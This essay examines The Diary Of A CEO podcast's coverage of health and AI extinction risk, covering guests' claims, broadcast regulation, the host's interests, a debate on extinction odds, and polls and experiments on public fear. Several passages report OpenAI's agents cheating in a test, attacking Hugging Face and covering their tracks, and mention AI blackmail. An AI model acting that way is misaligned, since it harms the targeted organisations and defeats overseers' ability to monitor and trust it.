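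That rule would have misled his listeners. If one person says a vaccine saved many lives and another says it did more harm than good, the midpoint is that it made no difference, which is also false. Bartlett added that people had once reacted horrifically to the ideas of the suffragettes, Gandhi and Martin Luther King. That is true, but people have also reacted that way to many ideas that deserved it.

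The Independent's Ross (2024), in *Steven Bartlett podcast Diary of CEO sharing harmful health claims*, printed the fullest reply from Flight Studio, Bartlett's production company. A spokesperson said that the team researches each guest thoroughly and offers them freedom of expression, and that progress comes from hearing a range of voices. The spokesperson also said the BBC had reviewed only 15 of nearly 400 episodes, and called it "misleading and frankly, disingenuous" to build a story on less than 4% of them.

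The percentage is correct, but it compares health episodes with everything the show had ever released, including interviews with founders about their revenue. Of the health episodes from those eight months, 65% contained potentially harmful claims. The spokesperson made a better point that some of the same guests had appeared on the BBC. The BBC also broadcasts Dragons' Den, where Bartlett invested in ear beads that supposedly treated the chronic illness ME. After complaints, the BBC added a disclaimer that the beads weren't a cure.

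The neurologist Steven Novella was harsher about the reply, arguing in *Podcast Pseudoscience* (2024) that by appealing to free speech Bartlett absolves himself of a journalist's responsibilities and is free to chase the largest audience. Novella compared the show with that of Dr Oz, an American television doctor. A 2014 study of Oz's recommendations found that evidence supported 46% of them, contradicted 15% and was missing for the other 39%. The BBC, by contrast, didn't report how many health claims Bartlett's guests made altogether, so the 14 bad ones could be most of what a listener heard or a small part of it.

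The BBC didn't study the AI episodes, so its numbers don't measure how many false claims those contain. Malhotra and Seyfried were arguing against most of their profession, whereas Hinton, Bengio and Russell are among the most respected people in theirs, and a large minority of AI researchers share their concern about extinction. A listener who believes Hinton might open another bank account as a precaution, but a cancer patient who believes Seyfried might refuse treatment that would save her life.

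Bartlett's interviewing style carries over from health to AI. He said nothing in response to Seyfried's claim about chemotherapy, and he later responded to Hinton's claim about viruses by asking about something else. By his own account, he had hired a full-time medical fact-checker by the time Hinton's episode came out, but a medical specialist would have no particular reason to query a figure for cyber-attacks. Looking for the truth in the middle would work no better for AI. If one guest puts the chance of extinction near 100% and another puts it at zero, the midpoint is about 50%, which neither guest's evidence supports.

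### Why the broadcasting rules don't apply

The BBC pointed out that Bartlett broke no broadcasting rules, because Ofcom, the British media regulator, doesn't regulate podcasts. Ofcom's Broadcasting Code applies to television and radio services, most of which need a licence. Podcasts don't need one. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom has some power over sites such as YouTube, but the act is mainly about illegal material and protecting children, and getting a statistic wrong isn't illegal.

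The same interview can be subject to Ofcom's code on one service but not on another. In 2020 London Real, an online show hosted by the former banker Brian Rose, interviewed the conspiracy theorist David Icke about Covid-19. When the local television channel London Live broadcast the interview, Ofcom ruled that the channel had broken the code because Icke had cast doubt on official health advice and Rose had left him largely unchallenged. The ruling applied to the television channel but not to Rose's website.

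Hinton's interview would probably have met Ofcom's rules if it had aired on radio. The code's strictest rule on accuracy covers news. For other factual programmes, Ofcom mainly considers whether they mislead people badly enough to cause harm, and one wrong figure about cyber-attacks is unlikely to do that. But under the code, broadcasters should also normally give people a chance to respond to serious allegations, so a radio producer would have had to decide what to do about the passage on Musk.

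### Bartlett's interests in AI

Bartlett earns money from companies that sell AI tools. Replit, whose chief executive had been a guest, sponsored Gawdat's 2025 episode. The notes to an early 2026 episode of The Diary Of A CEO list Wispr Flow, an AI dictation tool, among the sponsors. Bartlett also uses AI heavily, and he told Zitron that 95% of his staff use a tool such as ChatGPT every day.

He may have other interests. Private investors don't have to publish their holdings, so listeners depend on what he tells them. In Hinton's episode he said he part-owned two of the companies he was advertising. But in 2024 the Advertising Standards Authority, which oversees British advertising, banned two Facebook adverts in which he promoted the meal company Huel and the nutrition company Zoe, because they didn't disclose that he had invested in both. The founders of both companies had been guests on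 his show. Cécile Simmons, who studies disinformation at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, told the BBC that such stakes give him a further reason to focus on health.

The host has conflicting interests when he covers AI. Sponsors want listeners to try their software, but frightening episodes attract the audience that sponsors pay to reach. A company that sells dictation software has little to lose from a warning about superintelligence, which may even make AI sound impressive. It would lose more if a guest said that the tools don't work.

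### A sceptic on his own

In August 2026, more than three years after Gawdat's first warning, Ed Zitron called generative AI a con, and Bartlett told him, "You are the first person that I've spoken to that has that opinion." Zitron, who doubts nearly everything about AI, wasn't quite the first sceptic on the show. Scott Galloway had dismissed predictions of a job apocalypse as hype that May in The Diary Of CEO's *Scott Galloway* (2026), though his doubts were only about jobs.

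His argument is mainly about money. He said OpenAI lost $20.9 billion in 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together supply about 70% of the AI revenue of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Those three companies also invest in the two AI firms, and Amazon alone has put $50 billion into OpenAI this year, so in his view the big companies are partly paying themselves. He said stock analysts are counting on $400 billion or more from OpenAI and Anthropic over the next three and a half years, and he doesn't see where it will come from.

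Bartlett pushed back early, and harder than he had with Hinton. He said "con" was a strong word and asked about Zitron's sources, education and experience. He argued that these were the fastest-growing products in history and that revenue tends to follow once people find something useful. Zitron replied that people can hardly avoid AI when Google, Word and Amazon all push it at them. Bartlett said 88% of organisations regularly use it for at least one task, which matches a 2025 survey by the consultants McKinsey. The Census Bureau's figure for American businesses is lower, at 22%, because it counts every small firm. Zitron didn't challenge Bartlett's figure. He conceded that people use AI but said it still wasn't worth a trillion dollars.

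Bartlett's habit of putting things into plain words worked well here. Zitron said that a customer on ChatGPT's $200-a-month plan can use $14,000 worth of tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies charge. Bartlett restated this as a subsidy, in which he might cost a company $1,000, pay $100 and leave it to cover $900. Zitron corrected him, explaining that the $14,000 is what the tokens would sell for, not what they cost to produce, and that the companies don't publish the cost. He suggested that it might be 34 cents per dollar of the selling price. The heaviest users would then still be very unprofitable, costing about $4,800 a month, but most customers use far less than their plan allows.

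The host did not check some other numbers. Zitron said that Bristol uses 780 to 800 megawatts of power, less than the 1.2 gigawatts planned for a single data centre in Texas. British electricity use averages a little under half a kilowatt per person, so Bristol, with about 480,000 people, needs closer to 220 megawatts. He may have been counting gas and petrol too, in which case comparing the city with a data centre, which runs on electricity, understates his point.

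The chapter list in the notes to The Diary Of A CEO suggests that Bartlett kept pressing Zitron. Chapters cover whether Zitron's narrative might be helping AI companies, what would change his mind, and whether AI systems are already blackmailing people. In the blackmail chapter, which runs for more than seven minutes, Bartlett puts to Zitron, a sceptic, the evidence that Harris, Russell and Bengio had used. This is a sensible way to connect the interviews. "What would change your mind?" is also a good question for someone whose estimate of the extinction risk is a gut feeling.

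Bartlett could have asked about Zitron's record too. The software engineer Dan Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, describes how Zitron used figures that seem to come from Similarweb, an outside company that estimates web traffic, to argue that Facebook was losing users. Meta's own reports generally show people using its products more, and Luu calls Zitron's choice of figures cherry-picking. Zitron could still be right about OpenAI's losses, but his claim that AI companies can't become profitable is also a prediction. Two weeks before the episode, The Business Times reported in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (August 2026) that the run rate had about doubled in a year. Zitron distrusts such figures, with good reason, because companies project a year's revenue from a recent month or so and don't say exactly how. Even a generous allowance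 for that would leave very fast growth.

### The objection that it isn't science

Other sceptics accept that AI is powerful but object to the predictions. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US Science Envoy for AI who once led Twitter's work on the ethics of its algorithms, debated Yampolskiy on another show, hosted by Matthew Moore. The Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo also took part. *Roman Yampolskiy Loses It With AI Expert*, by seemorerocks, reproduces the video's description. According to that description, Yampolskiy estimates a 99.9% chance that AI could wipe out humanity within a century, and Chowdhury considers such predictions unscientific, alarmist and a distraction from AI's real dangers, though the wording may not be hers.

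If "unscientific" means that nobody can test the number, she is right, and the same goes for Hinton's 10 to 20%. Yampolskiy's figure has a further problem. In September 2026 he said that extinction was guaranteed if somebody built a general superintelligence. For the overall risk to be 99.9%, he would also have to be almost certain that somebody will build one this century. Yet he campaigns for a ban. If the ban had even a 1% chance of working, and AI could not cause extinction any other way, his figure couldn't be higher than 99%. The description may have dropped a condition he attached.

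Chowdhury also insists that AI is still a tool, and that companies use the fear of rogue machines to avoid responsibility. Her suspicion is reasonable, because "the AI did it" is a convenient excuse. But a company is still responsible for a machine that acts without instructions, just as an owner who leaves the gate open is responsible for what the dog does. People who fear rogue machines can also want strict liability for the companies, and Yampolskiy turned out to want something stricter.

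### Four envelopes

Bartlett had staged debates about AI on The Diary Of A CEO before, though not between people who had studied whether it could kill everyone. The panel for *AI AGENTS EMERGENCY DEBATE* in May 2025 consisted of a man who sells AI software, an entrepreneur and an evolutionary biologist. A year later, in *EMERGENCY DEBATE*, the investor Kevin O'Leary and the political commentator Cenk Uygur argued about whether AI would save the economy or destroy it. The debate of 17 September 2026 had a better panel. Yampolskiy and Soares have both spent years on AI safety, Zitron had just set out the opposite case, and McAfee studies how technology affects the economy.

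Bartlett asked each debater to seal an estimate of the chance of extinction in an envelope. Forecasters often collect independent estimates in the same way, so that nobody drifts towards the most confident person's view. Bartlett asked Zitron again at the end, which showed whether the debate had changed his estimate. Infobae published a detailed account in Spanish, so the debaters' exact words in English may differ.

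| Debater | Sealed estimate | At the end | What he would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | Guaranteed if somebody builds a general superintelligence | Unchanged | Ban general superintelligence and keep systems that do one task |
| Soares | Much more than 10% | Unchanged | A global treaty to monitor large training runs |
| Zitron | 0% | 1% | Cut the companies' computing power |
| McAfee | About 0%, a rounding error | Unchanged | Regulate only after AI visibly escapes control |

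The estimates don't all measure the same thing. Yampolskiy's is conditional, and Infobae mentions no deadline for any of them. Soares seems to have been responding to a current Anthropic employee who, after Coxon resigned, put the risk at more than 10% over ten years.

Zitron's move from zero to 1% is smaller than it looks, because he also changed what he was estimating. He kept his view that language models aren't a path to superintelligence, and his 1% was for human error involving chaotic software connected to critical infrastructure such as power or water. His estimate was still above the 0.38% that the typical superforecaster gave in 2022, and at the level Bengio considers too high to accept.

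The two sides came closest to agreeing about the attack on Hugging Face. All four debaters accepted that it had happened. Soares said that OpenAI's agents had cheated in their test and then gone out to cover their tracks. Zitron objected only to calling it something AI had done, saying it was the work of companies with hundreds of billions of dollars of equipment. He compared it to a chimpanzee with a gun. When he told the others that they agreed these companies were behaving recklessly, they said, "Absolutely." Later he said it was time to start arresting people, and Yampolskiy agreed with the direction.

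Bartlett suggested that the heads of AI companies talk openly about extinction because, if they kept quiet about what their staff discuss internally, employees would resign and reveal it, as Coxon had. Soares agreed, but Bartlett had no evidence, and the dates don't fit very well. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the public statement on extinction in May 2023, more than three years before Coxon resigned. They may have signed it simply because they believed it.

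Soares explained the race itself more convincingly. He said nearly every leading company exists because its founder thought somebody else shouldn't control AI. Musk got into AI because he didn't trust Google with it, and Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic. Soares added that he doesn't trust any of them with it either.

### The cost of waiting

McAfee accepted most of the evidence but didn't change his position. He said that OpenAI had done a terrible job of containing its agents, that cybersecurity had entered a new era, and that people, including him, had underestimated AI's progress for years. He was more worried about the harm a slowdown would cause. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and he thinks self-driving cars would prevent at least 90% of those deaths. He also doesn't trust a group of technocrats to decide which AI to allow.

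If every American car drove itself tomorrow, about 36,000 fewer people would die each year. Suppose delaying AI by a year meant losing those lives but slightly lowered the chance of extinction. With eight billion people alive, the delay would be expected to save more lives than it lost if it lowered that chance by more than about one in 220,000. If self-driving cars replaced all the world's traffic, preventing 90% of roughly 1.2 million deaths a year, the figure would be about one in 7,500. McAfee's argument therefore works only if the risk is tiny or a delay wouldn't reduce it.

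He could defend either. He could say that a delay in the United States might only let a less careful country get ahead, or that multiplying a guess by eight billion lives can justify stopping almost anything. But self-driving cars are a poor example for him, because Yampolskiy would keep systems that do one job, such as driving. New medicines would be a better example if general systems turn out to be the quickest way to find them.

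McAfee said that for him to ask for regulation, an AI would have to take over Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco, run people over and resist every attempt to shut it down for a week or a month. That is at least a clear condition, which few guests on either side have given. But only a failure that was public, slow and survivable would meet it, so it wouldn't help against the slow-acting virus that Hinton imagined.

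The other three wanted to act sooner but in different ways. In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Soares had already told Jon Bateman that the United States, China and other countries should act together (Bateman and Soares, 2025). His treaty and Zitron's cut in computing power both depend on governments' ability to find and count large data centres. Both would become less effective as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power. Yampolskiy's ban avoids that problem but requires somebody to decide when a system has become general, which is hard when the same chatbot already writes software, drafts letters and answers medical questions.

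Each plan would have had trouble preventing the July attack. It happened while OpenAI was testing its agents, so inspectors who watched only training runs would have missed it. The agents weren't superintelligent, so Yampolskiy's ban wouldn't have covered them. A large enough cut in computing power might have kept OpenAI from building the agents, but Zitron would still have had to persuade governments to impose it on a technology he describes as a con.

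## What effect have the episodes had?

Bartlett's debate on extinction passed 1.6 million YouTube views in less than a day, Infobae reported, which is a lot even for The Diary of a CEO. The show's channel has more than 12 million subscribers and about 850 million views, or roughly a million for each of the 799 episodes released by February 2026. In June 2025, the month of Hinton's interview, The Times reported that the show was gaining 300,000 to 500,000 subscribers a month. That December, Spotify announced that the show had overtaken Joe Rogan's podcast as the most popular on its service in Britain.

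Few academic papers on AI safety will reach an audience this large. But the figures don't measure how many people heard a warning to the end, believed it or acted on it.

### Counting listeners

YouTube counts a view when somebody chooses a video and watches it for a short time, usually said to be about 30 seconds. Under the advertising industry's standard for podcasts, a download counts once an app has fetched a minute of audio, even if nobody plays it. YouTube would count a view from someone who stopped watching Hinton's interview after a minute, though that person would have heard the joke about plumbers without his reasons for the advice.

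If the debate's viewers watched for 25 minutes on average, its 1.6 million views would amount to 40 million minutes, equivalent to about 330,000 people watching the full two-hour debate. That would still be a large audience for an argument about superintelligence, but about a fifth of the view count.

A third measure is monthly listeners, which Forbes put at 50 million in December 2024. A few weeks earlier, Steven Bartlett had announced that the show had reached a billion views and listens on Apple, Spotify and YouTube since 2017. Fifty million listeners would mean at least 50 million plays in one month, a twentieth of the total for the previous seven years. That is possible for a fast-growing show, but someone who uses both YouTube and Spotify may also be counted as two listeners.

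The announcement quotes an executive at Flight Studio on the "positive impact it's having on our audience", but the billion plays measure only how often people pressed play.

Bartlett's remark about the ages and sexes of his listeners is only a rough guide. Rephonic's *The Diary Of A CEO*, a page from a company that sells podcast data, offers subscribers a more detailed breakdown by sex, age, country, income, education and political leaning. Rephonic calls this data "predictive", so the figures are estimates rather than counts of listeners.

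### Jobs in the headlines

Many people who never listened to an episode read about one. Five days after Yampolskiy's interview, Burleigh reported in Fortune his forecast that 99% of people could lose their jobs, but she didn't mention extinction. She introduced him as a leading voice in AI safety without explaining the dangers he warns about. She also grouped him with Bill Gates, who predicts a two-day working week, and Jensen Huang, who predicts a four-day one, and wrote that Yampolskiy saw an upside in the free time. A reader could easily have thought he was optimistic about AI apart from its effect on jobs.

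Hinton's warning fared a little better. *'Godfather of AI' says the technology will create massive unemployment* (Ma, 2026), an article in Fortune, drew mainly on his interview with the Financial Times. It also repeated what he had told Bartlett seven months earlier, that he expects more efficient doctors to find plenty of extra work. Extinction came up later, in one sentence, which gave his full range of 10 to 20%. The episode's description had given only the upper figure.

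Ma also reported that Hinton denied that he had left Google to speak out, and quoted him as adding, "there's a lot of stuff on Netflix I haven't had a chance to watch". Fortune's readers therefore got a more accurate account of his departure than people who watched only the opening montage of his episode.

Other outlets led with the danger. Tom's Guide ran its article on Hinton's interview under the headline "We would have been better off never developing it". Infobae opened its report on the September debate by asking whether AI could make humanity extinct. It concluded that no data could settle the debaters' percentages, but that the companies' recklessness could be tied to a specific date, report and name.

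These few articles can't show how the press as a whole covered the episodes, but they do suggest why the forecasts about work spread so easily. Business magazines have a section for careers but not for extinction risk, and readers can understand a figure such as 99% without the argument behind it. Yampolskiy's conditional warning about extinction is harder to fit into a headline.

### What people say they fear

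By September 2026, most Americans told pollsters they were worried about AI and human survival, though the size of the majority depended on the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked how concerned people were that future AI might threaten human survival. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), the research firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults in a poll for Politico how great the risk was that AI would destroy humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares its latest figures with those from 2023.

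| Subject of the question | Americans' answers | Pollster |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a threat to human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned | Quinnipiac |
| AI destroying humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant risk, 26% moderate risk | Public First |
| AI causing the end of humanity | 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives concerned | YouGov |
| The greater worry | 52% people using AI to do harm, 33% AI agents acting by themselves | Quinnipiac |

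In a poll, about one American in six said that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, a far bleaker view than Hinton's. Reports of the poll obscured how serious the answers were. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds warned of "moderate risk", but only 26% chose that answer, and 37% chose a higher level of risk.

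Public First put the same questions to people in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a report in Ukrainian, between 55% and 65% of people in each of the six countries saw at least a moderate risk. On average, 12% thought destruction was almost certain.

The last row of the table shows that more Americans fear what people will do with AI than what AI will do on its own, which is closer to the views of Hinton and Gawdat than to the episode titles.

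Fear of AI hasn't led most Americans to want its development stopped. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not end it, and that they are optimistic about its scientific benefits. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop until somebody could evaluate the safety of powerful systems. Both positions fall well short of the permanent ban on general superintelligence that Yampolskiy wants. Independent safety standards had much broader support, with 86% in favour even if the standards slowed companies down.

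These answers also come from people a pollster has just asked about AI. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, a group that campaigns on AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that, without prompting, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Someone who tells a pollster they are "very concerned" about AI may rarely think about it otherwise.

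### Young people and their plans

The show's audience includes many people who are still choosing a career, and young people have become much more worried about AI. According to Pew Research Center figures reported in TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026), the share of Americans under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 63% in 2024 to 73%.

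Students have mixed views of AI. Seismic found that 60% of them feared they would struggle to find work in a world with AI, and 57% felt daunted by the future. Yet in a survey by King's College London, 43% of British university students thought AI was positive for humanity, compared with 24% of the public, according to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*. These findings are compatible, because a student may expect AI to cure diseases and still fear that it will make work hard to find. Among the British public as a whole, 41% said they were afraid of AI, but that figure measures general fear, not how many people lose sleep over AI or need help with anxiety.

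These surveys also don't show what anyone decided to study. Hinton's advice to become a plumber might have sent some listeners to trade school, but young Americans were already moving that way. According to the National Student Clearinghouse, enrolment at community colleges with a vocational focus rose by 16% in 2023, two years before his interview. Any increase since June 2025 would have to be compared with that trend before it could be attributed to Hinton.

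LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports a September 2026 poll by Opinium, which found that almost one in four Britons had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings that it could threaten humanity. Among 18- to 34-year-olds, it was about a third. Most of them had cut down rather than stopped. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of Britons still use it every week. The two polls are compatible, since someone who cut down from daily to weekly use would fit both.

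However, people are not very good at explaining their own behaviour. In the 1970s, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers tended to pick the pair furthest to the right, but said they had chosen it for its quality. Some of the Britons who told Opinium that the warnings had put them off may have been losing interest anyway. Using a chatbot less also does almost nothing to reduce the risk of extinction, which depends on what companies build.

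### What extinction messages do

Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide who sees a warning. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They tested the common complaint that talk of extinction takes attention away from harms AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation.

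Participants read five headlines with short introductions about catastrophe, immediate harms or the benefits of AI, depending on their group. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in liveliness. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

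In the first experiment, the headlines about catastrophe raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, about the same as moving 28 people in every 100 up by one point. In the third experiment, the rise was 0.25 points. People still rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophe.

The evidence on whether extinction warnings distract people from immediate harms was mixed but mostly reassuring. In the second experiment, the catastrophe headlines lowered people's rating of the impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. But the researchers were testing 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look significant by chance even if none were true. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the threshold. The third and largest experiment found a slight increase, too small to distinguish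 from zero.

Reading five headlines is quite like reading five episode titles, which are all most people see of the show when they scroll past it on YouTube. The experiments are therefore better evidence about the effect of the titles than about the effect of the two-hour interviews. They suggest that an alarming title can make a catastrophe seem a little more possible to people who read no further, without making them care less about deepfakes or bias.

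The experiments also leave out institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's work. Individuals may be able to worry about two things at once, but a regulator with a fixed budget or a newspaper with one front page has to choose.

Campaigners want to know whether extinction warnings make people act. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Each person saw four messages at a time and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Jobs ranked first and children second. Extinction ranked last overall, though it did slightly better among 18- to 24-year-olds.

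The paper explains this mainly by psychology. People avoid reminders of death, find exponential growth hard to grasp and respond best to things they can connect with their own lives. It cites "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of a book that Soares wrote with Yudkowsky, as an example of a message that may provoke denial.

A test like this ranks messages against one another, so the last of the six could still move people. Most of the researchers also work for organisations that campaign or advise campaigners, and their conclusion supports the strategy they recommend. But one result from their focus groups counts against the message they favour. People cared deeply about losing their jobs but rarely saw it as a political matter, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. This is awkward for a show that follows its warnings with career advice, because the part of the message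 that listeners care about most is also the part they are most likely to treat as a private problem.

None of these experiments included a messenger. On The Diary of a CEO, the warning comes from a Nobel Prize winner talking to a host whom regular listeners may feel they know. In *Podcasts as a Source of News and Information* (2023), the Pew Research Center found that 87% of Americans who hear news on podcasts expect it to be mostly accurate. More than a third of podcast listeners said they had tried a lifestyle change, such as a new diet or exercise routine, because of a podcast. These findings suggest an interview could be more persuasive than a headline, but Pew asked about podcasts in general, and trying a new diet is easier than campaigning for a treaty.

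### Did the podcasts do it?

None of these polls or experiments isolates the effect of The Diary of a CEO or any similar show. Fear of AI rose while the episodes were coming out, but too much else happened in that period to tell how much the episodes contributed.

The timing of changes in public opinion is poor evidence that the episodes had a large effect. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. Gawdat's first interview came out during those months, but so did GPT-4, and hundreds of millions of people tried ChatGPT. The share was 50% in June 2025, in a survey Pew finished just before Hinton's interview, which makes it a fair baseline for the run of episodes that followed. A year later it was still a little over 50%. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than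 good in their daily lives hardly changed between March and September 2026.

Fear of extinction in particular has grown, but unevenly. YouGov found that between 2023 and 2026 the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while among conservatives it fell from 45% to 44%. Party politics is a more likely explanation for this difference than interviews with scientists, which should also have worried the conservatives who heard them, though perhaps few did. In September 2026 the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, and President Trump rejected the idea because he wants America to lead the race.

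The September polls also followed other major AI news. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a thread that, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), dominated headlines and cable news. His post had 24.1 million views within about two days, fifteen times as many as Bartlett's debate had on its first day. The comparison overstates Coxon's relative reach, because X counts a view whenever a post appears on somebody's screen. But the post reached people who would never choose a two-hour podcast.

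Several large media outlets then covered the subject at the same time. YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* in response to that week's warnings. LBC's examples of what had alarmed people were King Charles and Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The day after Bartlett's debate, WNYC's public radio programme On the Media released the episode *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*, in which the New Yorker writer Joshua Rothman discussed how some accounts exaggerate AI's power and others play it down.

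Bartlett's debate can't have influenced the Politico poll, because Public First finished polling two days before the debate came out. Even if it had come out earlier, its effect would have been hard to detect. If each of the first day's 1.6 million views had come from a different American adult, and the debate had changed all their minds, the national figure would have moved by 0.6 percentage points, since the country has about 270 million adults. The poll's margin of error was 2.2 points. Three years of episodes, clips and news stories could have had a much larger effect, but it would have been gradual and hard to separate from the effect of everything else people heard about AI.

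Comparing listeners with non-listeners wouldn't show the episodes' effect either. People who choose an interview called "We've Already Lost Control" are probably more worried than average to begin with, and YouTube then recommends similar videos to them.

Researchers could get around this by paying a random half of a large sample to watch one episode and surveying everyone a month later. Suppose 40% of the paid group watched it, compared with 2% of the others, and fear of extinction was 4 percentage points higher in the paid group. That difference would come entirely from the extra 38% who watched because they were paid, so the episode would have raised fear among them by 4 ÷ 0.38, or a little over 10 points. Bartlett's team could run a simpler test with the people who see its episodes before release, asking them before and after they watch how likely they think it is that AI will kill everyone.
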